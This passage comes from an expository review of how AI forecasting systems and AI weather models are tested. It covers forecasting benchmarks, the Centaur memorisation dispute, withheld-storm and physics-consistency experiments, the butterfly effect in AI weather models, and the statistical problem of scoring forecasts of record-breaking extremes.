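The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The other test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time.

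Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Metaculus avoids this problem in its comparison by recruiting a human team every season, and it gets a similar result.

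A harder objection is that a model may score well by copying other people's forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price works as a forecast. According to Good Judgment, the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Such a model is repeating the crowd's answer, which differs from remembering the outcome but tells us equally little about the model's own judgment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. At least 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast did not clearly beat it either, so beating the price is a very demanding standard.

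Copying the market price is fine for someone who only wants a good forecast on a question that has a market, but it can't be done for questions that have none. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the market price and scoring only how much the system improves on that price.

Live questions don't remove luck. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score,

$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25. A reckless one assumes a winner and answers 0% or 100% throughout, which gives a perfect score of 0 half the time and the worst possible score of 1 otherwise. The reckless forecaster's average is 0.5, twice as bad, but it has an even chance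 of topping the leaderboard. If many systems enter, the winner is probably one that gambled and got lucky. Testing over several separate periods helps, and the Metaculus bots have now come close to the professionals in two seasons in a row.

So memory cannot explain the recent scores, but those scores mostly come from questions about what will happen over the next few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on these questions and asks how far the success extends. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect steady improvement and are preparing a new test.

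Even a correct conditional forecast may not describe the effect of a decision. A recession might be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition win. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect, which they cannot do with a real economy.

### Changing the question in the Centaur dispute

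Many tests cannot use future events, so researchers look for memorised answers by changing the questions. If they reword a problem so that its answer changes, a model that memorised the original will give the old answer. They can also remove information that a solver would need, in which case a model that still succeeds must be getting the answer some other way.

A model may fail a reworded question just because it is harder than the original, so the tester should check that people find the two versions equally difficult. Results from either method also date quickly. For example, a model's failure on reworded questions is weak evidence about a model released two years later.

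A recent dispute about this kind of test concerns Centaur, a model of human behaviour. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues trained the language model Llama further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). Each record contained the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant chose. According to the critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted the choices of participants held out of training better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues also reported success on experiments with a different cover story or structure, or an entirely new subject.

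Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, published in *National Science Open*, suspected that the model was relying on statistical patterns in the records instead of understanding the tasks. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and altered its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in the experiment.
- They removed everything except the participant's sequence of choices.
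- They replaced the instructions with a misleading one, which told the model always to output the letter J when it reached the marker that comes before a choice.

The measure was how much probability Centaur gave to each choice the participant made. With either no instructions or the misleading instruction, Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two of the four. But it did significantly better with the original input than with any altered version, so it made some use of the context.

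Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. In the published experiment, the letter was J, and the score depended on what people had chosen, whether or not those choices were correct.

The result with only the choices is the strongest evidence for the critics. A model given only a string of letters has no information about the task, so its success on two tasks must come from regularities in the letters, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. However, such habits are a real part of how people behave, and a model of behaviour should capture them. The result may partly show that the specialised models leave them out.

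The misleading instruction is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood instructions would always answer J. But Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the record may show that the participant wasn't following any such rule. Centaur could then predict more accurately by ignoring the instruction. Removing the instructions has a similar weakness, because the remaining text often reveals the task. In the gardening task, for example, it describes each tree and gives the points that the participant won or could have won. Liu and Ding themselves raised this possibility about an earlier study by Xie and Zhu, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, which removed only the crucial parts of the instructions.

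Liu and Ding's evidence fits a shortcut better than overfitting, which is how they describe the problem. An overfitted model would have done badly on new participants, but Centaur did well. Those participants had taken part in the same experiments as the people in the training data, so any pattern peculiar to an experiment would have helped Centaur with both groups.

Live Science asked the team behind the *Nature* paper about the criticism but had received no reply when it published its article. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that four tasks could not refute the whole project but were enough "to shift the burden of proof".

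Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but dispute what they mean. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". He notes that an earlier version of the Centaur paper called it the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version makes a weaker claim.

Centaur may still help scientists find a mechanism even if it does not contain one. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues started with a simple rule for these choices and revised it after looking at the cases that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. The revised rule is readable by people and fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

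### What memorisation cannot explain

Memorisation is no longer a good general explanation of what language models do, though critics have often used it to explain their high scores. It is still fair to ask whether a model's score on any particular test comes from memorised answers.

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles designed so that memorised answers are of little use, because the solver has to work out unfamiliar rules. In the November 2026 results from ARC Prize (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first but 2.55% on the third. A developer who looked only at the first version would have thought the two models nearly equal.

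Mathematics provides a clearer case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Claude could draw on known theorems and techniques, as human mathematicians do. But nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the training data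 contained no proof to recall.

Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. An event with a 5% chance can happen without the forecast being bad, but Alexander describes a pattern of forecasters underestimating AI progress every year. Their good record on ordinary questions was apparently a poor guide to their accuracy on AI progress.

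Mathematicians can trust the proof without knowing how Claude works or how often it is wrong, because a computer has checked it. Nobody can check a forecast of next summer's electricity demand in that way before the summer is over.

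## Weather experiments: withheld storms and physics checks

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. Its input is a snapshot $x(t)$ of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity around the globe, and its output is the snapshot some hours later, usually 6 to 24:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = f\big(x(t)\big)$$

The program forecasts a week ahead by feeding each output back in as the next input. The usual training data is ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based models forecast by solving equations for air flow, heat and moisture. Most AI weather models contain no such equations, yet they now match or beat the best physics-based models on common measures of accuracy.

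Researchers have examined what these networks learn mainly by withholding one kind of weather from the training data and then testing whether the networks can forecast it, or by checking whether their forecasts obey known physical laws.

### Training a model without strong hurricanes

Extrapolation is prediction for cases outside the range of the training data. The power company could test it by training a model on its cooler years and forecasting its hottest one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test on tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the record.

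Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Pressure at sea level is normally about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). A typical Category 3 storm, on a scale that ends at 5, has a central pressure of about 987 hPa in the ERA5 weather dataset. The researchers prepared five versions of the 1979–2015 training data for FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022.

| Training data | Snapshots removed |
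|---|---|
| Complete | None |
| No strong storms | All those with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the total |
| Random removal | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

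They trained five networks on each version from different random starting values, 25 in all. Each took about a week to train on four high-end processors.

The random removal controls for the amount of training data. Deleting a snapshot because of one typhoon also deletes that moment's weather everywhere else, so the networks trained without strong storms had less data on other weather too. The control networks lost just as much data, with the same balance of seasons, but kept every strong storm. If the control networks do well and the others do badly, a general shortage of data cannot be the reason.

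The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which the researchers treated as Category 5. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per set of training data. Some forecasts started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa and others a day after.

On ordinary weather, the networks trained without strong storms scored about as well as those trained on the complete data or on data with random removals. They were also as good at forecasting Category 1 and 2 storms, and they predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the networks trained on complete data. But they could not forecast the strength of Category 5 storms. The other two groups followed the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks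 trained without strong storms, the pressure barely went below 980 hPa. If a forecast began before the storm reached 988 hPa, it followed the storm's growth for about a day and then nearly levelled off. If it began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Nearly all forecasts from the complete and random-removal networks predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane and had no warning that the forecast was unreliable. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because strong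 storms cover too little of the globe to have much effect on a global average.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

The "no strong storms" data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers applied the limit only to the tropics and winter storms at higher latitudes often reach such low pressures. These storms did not help the networks with hurricanes, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Winter storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, while hurricanes draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses and have their strongest winds close to the centre. In the tropical data, wind speeds rise steadily as pressure falls, but at higher latitudes very low pressure often occurs with light winds.

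Training on strong tropical storms from a different ocean did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast that every Category 5 test storm there would intensify, and for many they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on complete data. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than those trained on no strong tropical storms. Neither group matched the networks with complete data overall, which Sun and colleagues suggest may be because their training data included fewer intense storms.

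What FourCastNet learned about strong tropical cyclones worked in a new region, even though what it learned from weak ones did not work for stronger ones. The transfer between regions was not guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly reveal where a storm is, and the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up led by two of the same researchers, examined forecasts of a real event, the Dubai rainstorm of 16 April 2024. Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain that day, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). The study looked at average rainfall in a 100 km square around the city, which peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours according to ERA5. The highest figure for that square in the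 training data was 33 mm. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third AI model, FuXi, got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm.

GraphCast and AIFS could have forecast the 2024 Dubai storm by extrapolating from Dubai's own weaker storms or by learning from similar storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The training data for the northern hemisphere included storms of the same type with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. To decide between the explanations, the researchers capped the rain from these storms at 30 mm everywhere outside the Dubai area, left Dubai's own records unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to just over 30 mm, though it still predicted the winds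 and pressures correctly and its global scores hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the original success came from translocation.

This experiment is harder to interpret than the one with hurricanes because it capped the rain instead of withholding the storms. The altered data still contained storms with enough wind and moisture for 90 mm of rain, but labelled them as 30 mm. A network that used one general rule to calculate rain from wind and moisture would learn a false rule from those examples and apply it in Dubai too. The result therefore shows that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain in one region to others, but it is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated. The researchers note that an unambiguous test would require retraining the model from scratch, which they could not afford.

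GraphCast also underpredicted heavy rain that was within its training range. For the five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023, each with roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Part of the problem is that the forecasts are blurred. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, and the usual training penalty counts a slightly misplaced downpour twice, once where the rain fell and once where the model put it, so a model can reduce its penalty by spreading the rain thinly. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead. Rarity cannot explain this difference, because both forecasts were for the same event.

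A forecast that is too weak therefore does not by itself show a failure to extrapolate. The hurricane experiment deals with this problem by including a comparison with networks trained on the complete data. All the networks had the same design and training method, so they should be similarly prone to blurring.

### Whether other models would also fail

Sun and colleagues withheld storms from only one model, FourCastNet, which is old by the standards of the field. They chose it because it was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train, and it takes much less computing power to train than its successors. They expect other models to have the same limit because these models learn in the same basic way, but they describe this as speculation.

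Later and related studies have had mixed results. In *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024), researchers altered the starting conditions of a 2017 storm in California to represent a much warmer climate. Two of the AI models tested lost almost all the effect of the change within 24 hours. Those two use the network designs of the first two versions of FourCastNet, so the result is weak evidence about other designs.

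*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from StormGen, a program that generates possible sequences of rainfall. Its developers withheld the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then had it generate 32 versions of each from the initial rainfall. Many of these were more extreme than anything in the training data. But the developers also gave StormGen a setting for extreme storms, and a forecaster does not know which storm will become extreme. The test therefore shows that a network can produce storms beyond its training range, but not whether it could predict when one is coming.

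In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the atmosphere of 22 September 2022 that would turn Hurricane Fiona towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network for processes those equations leave out. The simulated storm's central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. It is hard to judge how realistic this is, because this version of the storm never happened and the model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

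Researchers have also scored AI forecasts of real record-breaking weather, and *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the claim that AI generally fails when weather exceeds past extremes. Such studies cover newer models and more types of weather, but they cannot control the models' training data.

### A law that accurate forecasts break

A model might fail to forecast unseen hurricanes because it never learned the physics that holds them together. Sun and colleagues checked one part of that physics, gradient-wind balance. Above the lowest layer of a tropical cyclone, where friction matters, air circles the centre with three forces nearly in balance. Pressure pushes the air inwards, while the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, push it outwards:

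$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed around the storm's centre, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ measures the strength of the Coriolis effect at the storm's latitude. $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, such as 500 hPa. $Z$ is lowest at the centre, and $\partial Z/\partial r$ is how steeply it rises outward.

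For example, at 20 degrees latitude and 50 km from the storm's centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a rise of about 5.4 metres for every kilometre outwards, and a wind of 35 metres per second requires half that. A forecast that combined the steeper slope with the slower wind would describe a storm that can't persist in that form.

In ERA5, the Category 5 storms satisfied this balance at all distances from the centre. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, where the wind is most destructive. The wind speeds implied by the pressure pattern were about the right magnitude but peaked too far from the centre.

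The networks trained on complete data violated the law no less than those trained without strong storms, within the margin of error, yet they could forecast Category 5 storms. Violating this law and failing to extrapolate are therefore separate faults, and adding the law to the training objective might make the winds more consistent without helping the model forecast unseen storms. The experiment did not include a network that satisfied the law, so it cannot show how well one would forecast unseen storms.

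Like FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather can produce physically inconsistent forecasts. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) examined one of its forecasts of Hurricane Lee and found the storm noisy and unrealistic.

### Disturbances that never occurred

Pangu-Weather did much better on other checks. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested it with four experiments that meteorologists have long used to study the atmosphere in simplified form. They started from steady average conditions, added one local disturbance at a time, and watched how its effects spread. The training data contained nothing like this, because the real atmosphere is never in its average state with only one disturbance.

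- **Steady heating in the tropics.** Theory predicts a particular pattern of winds and pressure around the heated area, called the Matsuno–Gill response, and large waves that travel towards the poles. Pangu-Weather produced both.
- **A disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific.** It grew into a realistic storm with warm and cold fronts. Small, intense polar storms also appeared without the researchers adding them.
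- **A small starting disturbance for a hurricane.** It developed into a realistic hurricane.
- **A local imbalance between wind and pressure.** The winds adjusted towards geostrophic balance, in which the Coriolis force offsets the push from high to low pressure and air flows around a low instead of straight into it.

Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model behaves in a physically realistic way. Their tests are strong evidence that it does more than replay past weather maps, because its training data contained no maps similar to the test conditions. Learning only which maps tend to follow others would not obviously lead a model to produce waves that travel in the right directions from an artificial heat source.

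The results are compatible with the hurricane experiment because the two studies tested different kinds of novelty. The idealised tests placed moderate disturbances in unfamiliar surroundings, while the hurricane experiment used a familiar type of storm that was stronger than any in the training data. A network could learn how air responds to moderate disturbances almost anywhere and still be unreliable for winds stronger than those it was trained on. Realistic-looking development is also a looser standard than satisfying an equation, since a simulated hurricane can form in the right way and still have winds that do not quite match its pressure.

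One good result for Pangu-Weather does not show that other AI models behave as well. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) compared four models in 60-day forecasts. Partway through, it supplied perfect values for one quantity, such as temperature, and checked whether the model also corrected the others, as the physical links between wind, temperature and pressure would require. The models differed widely. Aurora and Prithvi WxC, both trained as general-purpose models, corrected the other quantities sensibly even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails.

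### The missing butterfly effect

The butterfly effect usually means that a tiny change in today's weather can lead to very different weather later. Meteorologists also use the name for the stronger claim that very small errors grow much faster than large ones. This sets a limit on forecasting that better measurements cannot remove.

Suppose that forecast errors always double once a day. Each time the forecaster cuts the starting error to a tenth, the useful forecast gets about 3.3 days longer, and repeated cuts can extend it without limit. Now suppose that smaller errors grow faster, so that the first cut gains 3 days, the next 1.5, the next 0.75 and so on. The total gain then never exceeds 6 days, however many cuts are made. In the atmosphere, the fast growth begins in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, then spreads to larger weather systems until the weather becomes unpredictable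 after about two weeks.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig looked for this pattern in six AI models. They ran each model five times from starting conditions for 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. For comparison, they also ran ICON, a physics-based model, on a very fine grid. In ICON, a measure of the spread between the runs' winds grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way.

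Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth of small differences. GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and a later version of FourCastNet showed some, but it came from numerical noise and was scattered over the map with no close link to rain. The fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran NeuralGCM and FourCastNet on an ordinary processor, which calculates more precisely than a graphics processor. If they had checked only the growth rate, they would have mistaken rounding error in these two models for the butterfly effect. They avoided this by testing six features of the effect, including where the differences grow and which kinds of wind drive the growth.

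Kim, Yoon and colleagues at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology did a related check on GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that produces an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses the uncertainty. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of their 2026 study, describes how they split the energy of GenCast's high-altitude winds by the size of the weather pattern. For large patterns, such as major storms, the spread grew much as it does in the real atmosphere. Below about 400 km, the forecasts looked like random noise. The energy of the smallest patterns increased as the forecast went on, whereas in physics-based models it decreases. The swirling part of the wind and the part that flows outwards or inwards also became equally strong, as they would in pure noise. AIFS-ENS, the European Centre's AI ensemble, had the same fault.

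Selz and Craig had found that GenCast keeps a more realistic amount of small-scale energy than the other AI models. The two findings are compatible, since a forecast can contain about the right amount of small-scale variation but of the wrong kind. Selz and Craig also point out that the GenCast study examined the growth of ordinary forecast uncertainty, so it did not test the butterfly effect as they define it.

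### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found another way in which AI weather models differ from the atmosphere. They trained networks to work backwards from today's weather to yesterday's. This should be practically impossible over more than a short time, because friction and mixing constantly smooth out small differences in the air, much as heat from a hot spot spreads through a metal bar until the bar is evenly warm. Reversing the process means recreating those differences from almost no information, and any small error grows rapidly. When the researchers ran physical equations backwards, the calculation soon broke down.

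The backward network made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, and the forward network up to 9.1 days into the future. Neither network reproduced the butterfly effect. The researchers suspected that the training data explained both odd results. ERA5 leaves out small, fast processes such as individual clouds, and a model that steps from one day to the next isn't trained on what happens in between.

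They tested this in Lorenz 96, a set of equations that meteorologists use as a toy atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones, for small-scale processes. They trained six networks to run forward in time and six to run backward, all with the same design and training penalty. Within each direction, the networks differed only in how much of the system their data included. The networks trained on just the slow variables at long intervals behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well, could also run backward, and had no butterfly effect. The networks trained on every variable at every step behaved like the true system. Tiny errors grew rapidly, and backward runs blew up. But their forecasts of the slow variables had errors about seven times as large as those of the networks trained on less data.

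A network can forecast better after seeing less, probably because training only on the slow variables teaches it the average effect of the fast ones without requiring it to predict them. A network that does predict the fast variables soon gets them wrong, and these errors spread to the slow ones. In the networks with the least data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Similarly, for the simulated planets in an earlier section, a network that seemed to fit ellipses made smaller long-range errors than one that encoded Newton's force.

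The researchers found the same pattern in four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but it had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version had something resembling one, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. This is weaker evidence than the toy atmosphere result, because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step adds some error. Pangu-Weather's designers also meant the 1-hour version only to fill the gaps between longer steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the real butterfly effect, and they note that it produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

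Researchers disagree about why AI models miss the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig suggested that the cause is errors in reconstructions such as ERA5, which are far larger than the tiny differences in their test. The toy atmosphere's data had no such errors, yet removing the fast variables still made the effect vanish. Missing detail alone can therefore cause the problem, though errors in the data may add to it.

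None of this obviously harms ordinary forecasts. The real uncertainty about today's weather is so large that the slower growth of large errors dominates, and AI models reproduce that growth well. Selz and Craig warn that the fast growth of small errors may matter more in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America. It matters much more if scientists use the models to estimate how far ahead weather could ever be forecast. In ICON simulations the limit is 12 to 13 days, by the threshold that Selz and Craig chose, while simulations with Pangu-Weather and Aurora imply no limit. An AI model may therefore be credible for forecasting next week's weather but not for estimating this limit.

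### Whether the models use a different physics

All these tests compare AI models with the physics that people already use. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) ask whether the networks might be solving physical equations of their own. They propose that a network in effect represents the atmosphere as a collection of particles, one for each point on its internal grid. A particle's position is the list of internal values at that point, so it moves through an abstract space, not through the air. As the data pass through the network's layers, the particles move towards a state that minimises a learned quantity similar to the free energy of a physical system.

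Part of their evidence is that AI models of different designs and sizes represent the atmosphere internally in similar ways. In slides on the same work, Craig and colleagues also report that the AI models' errors resemble one another more than they resemble those of physics-based models. They also examined the layers of GraphCast and Aurora and found that early layers change large weather patterns and later layers change smaller ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

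Similar internal values and similar errors could equally mean that the models have found the same physics or that they have picked up the same shortcuts, since most of them learned from the same reconstructions of past weather with similar training penalties. The order in which the layers work is more specific evidence, though a network could work out the broad pattern before the details for other reasons. The proposal is still a hypothesis. Even if it is correct, the faults near the centre of a hurricane are still errors, because the winds and pressures in a real storm obey gradient-wind balance, and a network's forecast should too, whatever equations it uses internally.

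## Forecasts of record-breaking weather and the dispute over how to score them

A place's hottest, coldest or windiest day on record is a natural test of whether a model can extrapolate. Researchers can compare past forecasts with what happened, without having to withhold storms or train a new model. Several teams did this in 2026, partly with the same forecasts, and reached opposite conclusions. They disagree largely about how to score a forecast of a rare event.

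### A year of broken records

The dispute began in April 2026, when *Science Advances* published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they looked up the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the years that most of the AI models had trained on. They counted any value in 2020 beyond those limits as a record, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

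Not all of these records involve dangerous weather. A mild January day in Siberia can set a January heat record without being warm by ordinary standards. One heatwave can also set thousands of records because it covers many cells and lasts for days, so there are far fewer separate events than records.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They measured the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower errors than HRES on temperature for most forecast lengths, and all three AI models had lower errors on wind for nearly all of them.

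The order reversed for record-breaking weather, where HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. Its lead was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The overall averages did not show the reversal because heat records make up fewer than one in a thousand of the year's cases. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018.

The AI models also forecast too few records, and their forecasts of the records that occurred were not extreme enough. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record. HRES's errors on cold records stayed nearly constant, and on heat and wind records it tended to fall only slightly short. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

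Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Carbon Brief). Co-author Sebastian Engelke went further, saying in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

### Why a correct forecast can look too low

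GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single number for each place and time, and their developers trained them mainly to keep errors such as the squared error small. Suppose a forecaster must give one number $c$ for an outcome $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

This is smallest when $c = \mu$. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes given what is known when the forecast is made.

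For example, if tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 30 degrees and a 10% chance of reaching 40, the best single forecast is 31. On the one day in ten that reaches 40, this forecast is nine degrees too low. Someone who examined only those days would conclude that the model cannot forecast heat, although the model has the odds right.

The effect gets larger as the selected outcomes get more extreme. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution and the forecast is exactly the mean. If a researcher keeps only the outcomes more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean, the average shortfall, in standard deviations, is

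$$\frac{\varphi(k)}{1-\Phi(k)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve at $k$ and $1-\Phi(k)$ is the share of outcomes beyond it.

| Outcomes kept | Share of all outcomes | Average shortfall (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 |
| More than 1 above the mean | 16% | 1.53 |
| More than 2 above | 2.3% | 2.37 |
| More than 3 above | 0.13% | 3.28 |

With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a perfect forecast is on average 4.7 degrees too low for the outcomes in the third row and 6.6 degrees for those in the fourth. The shortfall also rises almost in a straight line, the pattern that Zhang and colleagues read as a cap. *Beyond the record*, an October 2026 paper by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, proves more generally that, for any distribution of outcomes, selecting extremes makes a perfect conditional-mean forecast look too low, and raising the threshold can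 never reduce the shortfall. A growing shortfall is therefore not enough to show that a model has a cap.

Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, after *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) by Lerch and colleagues. If only disasters count toward the score, the best strategy is to predict disaster every day. In the normal example, a forecaster who added 2.37 standard deviations to every forecast would have an average error of zero on outcomes beyond 2 standard deviations, but would be badly wrong the rest of the time. According to *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016), scoring only the extremes "discredits even the best possible forecast".

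A stress test can therefore be badly designed even when all its data are real. The power company would make this mistake if it picked the ten days with the highest demand and compared two models on those days alone. A model that always forecast too much would probably win. Picking the ten hottest days is fair, because temperature is one of the models' inputs and a good model's forecasts account for it. A tester can safely select cases using any information available to the model when it made the forecast, but not using the outcome.

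### What selection leaves unexplained

The selection effect does not explain why HRES did better than the AI models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was not like for like. HRES is a single run of the physical equations, so it represents one possible future instead of an average and can reach extreme values that an average would smooth away.

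This objection is right about the AI models but incomplete about HRES. If HRES were a random draw from the correct normal distribution, it would also fall short by 2.37 standard deviations on average on outcomes beyond 2 standard deviations, because the draw would not depend on which days turned out extreme. Its squared error would be larger than that of the mean, because the draw adds its own random variation. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on the records, perhaps better information about the coming weather, a tendency to forecast more extreme values than it should, or an easier set of data to match.

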